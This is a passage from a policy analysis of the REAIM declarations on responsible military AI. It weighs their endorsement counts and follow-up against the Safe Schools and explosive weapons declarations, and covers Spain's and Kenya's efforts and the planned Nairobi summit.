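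The comparison has no group of non-endorsers, so it cannot show how much of the decline the declaration caused. Soldiers would also leave schools if the fighting moved away from towns. In Sudan, reported incidents rose over the whole period, even though the country sent all army divisions an order in 2017 not to use schools and soldiers left at least three of them the next year.

Changes to written rules are easier to trace. New Zealand's 2019 military manual refers to the guidelines by name. In 2020 the Central African Republic made it a crime to attack or occupy a school, punishable by ten to twenty years in prison, according to GCPEA's *Use the Guidelines for Protecting Schools and Universities From Military Use*. But endorsement doesn't always come before the rule change. Denmark's manual already called for restraint in September 2016, eight months before Denmark endorsed the declaration.

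The latest figures, from a GCPEA study covering 2024 and 2025, show that attacks on education rose by more than 40 per cent, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global surge in attacks on education continues rising more than 40 percent* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Global attacks on schools rise 40 per cent* reports that armed forces and armed groups occupied schools or universities in 1,912 recorded cases, up 91 per cent on the previous two years. Lisa Chung Bender, GCPEA's director, called the findings a warning that "the global norms that once protected children are collapsing".

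These totals are worldwide and include armed groups and governments that never endorsed the text, so they do not show that the earlier decline in the 13 countries has reversed. But the text has nearly three times as many endorsers as the Pathways and a much simpler rule, and it has not prevented a steep rise in what it was meant to stop.

### The declaration on explosive weapons

In November 2022 governments met in Dublin to endorse a declaration on protecting civilians from explosive weapons, such as artillery and large bombs, in towns and cities. Its list of endorsers grew in almost the opposite way. The *List of endorsing states* (2022) from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs has 83 names for the opening day, including the United States and Britain. All but the Holy See and Palestine are UN members, so 42 per cent of the UN's membership endorsed the declaration that day.

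If a third of states were enough to start a cascade, one should have followed, but three years later the total was 89 (Boillot 2025, *An Assessment of Implementation of the Political Declaration*). Most governments willing to endorse may have done so on the first day. Endorsement may also have been too weak a form of adoption to put pressure on other governments.

| Text | Endorsers at the launch | Latest count |
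|---|---|---|
| Safe Schools Declaration | 37 (May 2015) | 123 (June 2026) |
| Explosive weapons declaration | 83 (November 2022) | 89 (November 2025) |
| REAIM Pathways to Action | 35 (February 2026) | 45 (July 2026) |

The number of countries that endorse a document at its launch is therefore a poor predictor of how many eventually will. The Pathways, which 35 countries endorsed in A Coruña, could still gain endorsements as the Safe Schools Declaration did, though that declaration had passed 50 within about seven months.

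Boillot's paper also draws on a survey of what the endorsers did next, run by the Explosive Weapons Monitor, a civil society project. Of the 89 endorsers, 32 replied. Nearly all of the 32 had named someone to coordinate the work, but most were still reviewing their laws and doctrine and had not yet changed them. Governments with something to report were probably more likely to reply, so the survey may overstate progress among the endorsers as a whole.

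A few states had gone further. Austria's defence ministry wrote an implementation plan. Switzerland assigned responsibility for each paragraph of the declaration to particular offices, and the legal department of Belgium's armed forces issued a circular explaining what the text meant for them. These are small bureaucratic steps, but they make the declaration part of some military staff's duties.

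Many other governments answered by citing their existing policies on international humanitarian law. Boillot objects that the declaration was meant to limit explosive weapons in cities more than those policies did. States that endorse REAIM documents could easily give the same answer. A NATO member could cite the alliance's AI principles as proof that it follows the Pathways, and nobody could tell whether endorsing had changed anything.

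Explosive Weapons Monitor's *From commitment to practice* uses cases involving endorsing states to argue that endorsement alone does not prevent civilian harm. It notes that even precision-guided weapons kill bystanders through blast and fragments. The same problem applies to military AI, because a bomb can kill people next door even when a program has picked the right building.

### What companies and civil society could and could not do

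Paragraph 5 of the REAIM Pathways attributes the summits' "distinct added value" to their multistakeholder character, which lets governments draw on technical, legal and industry knowledge to test practical ideas. One of Spain's aims for the 2026 summit was to deepen this multistakeholder character, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026*.

Outsiders did much of their work on panels. Grupo de Tratamiento de Imágenes' *REAIM 2026*, a news item from a university research group in Madrid, describes a 50-minute session in A Coruña on predictive maintenance and logistics. Carlos R. del Blanco, one of the group's professors, explained how AI can analyse sensor data to catch equipment failures early, and the other speakers included Matt Alhaery of IBM. An official responsible for aircraft repairs could learn something useful from such a session, but it is harder to see how it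 would make a government more cautious about choosing targets.

Outside experts had more influence on the text through the Global Commission, although governments dropped or weakened most of its demanding proposals. Researchers and companies could advise, but they could not vote on the wording or make a government follow it.

A company could declare that it accepts the Pathways, but the official list names only states, so it would not show whether any company has.

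A supplier could also do a lot without declaring anything. The company that makes the target-ranking program could build in a log that users cannot switch off, which would give every army that bought the program the audit trail that paragraph 18 recommends. But the same company profits from quick sales, so it has a reason to argue for loose test requirements. A ministry needs the knowledge of the company's engineers but would be unwise to let them set the standard for passing the tests.

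With the other two declarations, civil society did much of its most useful work after governments had agreed on the text. GCPEA gathers reports of soldiers in schools from the UN, aid groups and the press. Together with groups such as Geneva Call, it has trained soldiers, police and armed groups on the guidelines, and Save the Children got attacks on education included in a NATO training scenario. Under the explosive weapons declaration, governments had no formal duty to report, but the first follow-up conference recommended regular updates, and campaigners then sent out the survey. Austria, Ireland, Norway and the European Union helped pay for the resulting paper.

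In *The Safe Schools Declaration*, Minor (2021) concludes from this kind of work that governments should plan the follow-up while they are still drafting, use practical exercises and toolkits, and win over ministries whose priorities may conflict. REAIM does well on the last point. Defence ministers have attended from early on, and senior officers spoke in A Coruña. By contrast, Boillot found that in many countries foreign ministries lead on explosive weapons, while defence ministries and armed forces take little part.

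REAIM is weaker on follow-up, partly because its natural allies have other goals. Stop Killer Robots, for instance, is working for a treaty and has little reason to spend time asking Ghana or Panama for an audit trail.

Military AI would also be much harder for outsiders to monitor than the military use of schools. A teacher or an aid worker can report soldiers sleeping in a classroom, but nobody outside the headquarters can see an officer approve a target in ninety seconds. Monitors would depend on records that the Pathways encourage armies to keep but do not ask them to publish. This may be the hardest difference between REAIM and Safe Schools to overcome, because more endorsements would not remove it.

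### What Spain and Kenya have done

Some governments have built further work around the summits. Spain held a national conference on responsible military AI in Jaén in November 2025, before the A Coruña summit, and planned a second in Soria for 22 and 23 September 2026. The second conference's aims include a permanent channel between the defence ministry and industry, more involvement of universities, and preparation for future REAIM summits, according to *II Conference on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, an event page from the Spanish state-owned engineering company Isdefe.

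Another aim was to protect "technological sovereignty" by fostering Spanish development of responsible AI. The Spanish Ministry of Defence's *El Ministerio de Defensa celebrará en Soria la II Jornada* (2026) also describes a meeting of Spanish companies, universities and research centres. So the follow-up is partly industrial policy. This may be useful, since a ministry that talks to its suppliers every year can explain its test requirements before they build the product. But a domestic trade conference is unlikely to spread a norm to other countries.

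Kenya has worked more on persuading its neighbours. It hosted an African workshop in June 2024 and a second round of consultations in August 2025, with representatives of 17 African countries, according to the Kenyan Ministry of Defence's *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027*. Kenya's armed forces are also developing skills and rules for AI through a centre for AI and cyber work.

Only four African states, including Kenya, were on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of endorsing states in July 2026. At least 13 of the 17 countries at the 2025 consultations had therefore not endorsed the resulting text. The meetings may still have helped officials work out their views, which many had not done before.

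In these announcements, neither Spain nor Kenya credits a REAIM text with a new legal review, a training course or a rule for buying software, any of which would be stronger evidence of a norm than another conference. It may be too early to expect such changes from the Pathways, which are ten months old, since New Zealand and Switzerland took about four years to put Safe Schools into their manuals. But the Call to Action is almost that old and will reach four years in February 2027.

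### With or without the great powers

Harjani and Liu, writing for RSIS, argue that REAIM can stay relevant without the United States and China because middle powers started it and can keep it going. The landmine treaty and the Safe Schools Declaration support their argument, since both gained wide support without the United States, China or Russia.

Like-minded states also have some leverage as buyers. If most of the 45 endorsers wrote the same test requirements and audit trails into their contracts, a company that wanted to sell to Germany, Japan and South Korea would have to meet them. It might then find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere, including to the Pentagon. This has not happened, and it would depend on governments using their purchasing power.

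The opposing view is that rules do little without the leading users of military AI, which is Finnemore and Sikkink's point about critical states. A landmine ban protects farmers in the countries that accept it even if others stay out, but a norm about targeting software protects civilians only if the army doing the targeting accepts it. The Dutch ministers had made the same point about a treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are missing from the 2026 list. The list still includes Britain, France, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine, which are not marginal states. In early 2025, RSIS named the war in Ukraine as one of the two where the rapid adoption of military AI was most visible.

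The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, about three weeks after the summit, was an early test. Palantir's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and AI's role in it is still disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

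The case supports the sceptics in one respect. Neither attacking state had endorsed the Pathways, the newest text, so neither was committed to it. But the United States had endorsed the two earlier REAIM texts and, in 2022, the declaration on explosive weapons, and it had detailed policies of its own. Endorsing the Pathways as well might have changed very little. The audit trails that the Pathways recommend would have helped investigators after the strike, but the Pentagon could still have kept them secret.

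Which side is right depends a good deal on the measure. An army that trains its operators and tests its software makes fewer mistakes whatever its enemies do, so like-minded states can reasonably adopt those measures without their rivals. A hotline for software faults works only if a rival takes part. Slowing down a decision to strike falls in between. It protects civilians, but Brekelmans's prisoner's dilemma applies fully, since a commander who expects the enemy to fire first will be reluctant to accept the delay.

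### A fourth summit in Nairobi

Kenya announced on 19 June 2026, at a UN research institute's conference in Geneva, that it would host the fourth summit in Nairobi, the first in Africa. The original dates were 7 and 8 April 2027, but *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*, published by Kenya's Ministry of Defence in October 2026, gives 14 and 15 April.

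Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said the summit would focus on turning commitments into action by strengthening institutions, training people and getting governments, armed forces, companies and researchers to work together. Kenya has also kept the founders, South Korea and the Netherlands, involved. Its UN mission held a side event on REAIM with them in New York.

Neither of the Kenyan ministry's announcements mentions a fourth text for governments to endorse. Harjani and Liu had suggested that a future summit might move away from such documents and work on putting limits into practice. That would avoid another count of endorsements, and some governments might be more comfortable taking part if they knew nobody would ask them to sign. However, it would also remove the easiest measure of support.

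Kenya also hosted the 2025 Safe Schools conference, where governments were due to review progress on a ten-year-old text, according to GCPEA's *Protecting Education in Conflict* (2025). The Nairobi summit could review progress on the Pathways in the same way. Its organisers could ask each of the 45 endorsers whether it has appointed a responsible AI officer, how it tests software before buying it, and what it changed after the last mistake. Some would not reply, as most did not in the explosive weapons survey, but the replies would provide a first count of governments that have taken such steps.
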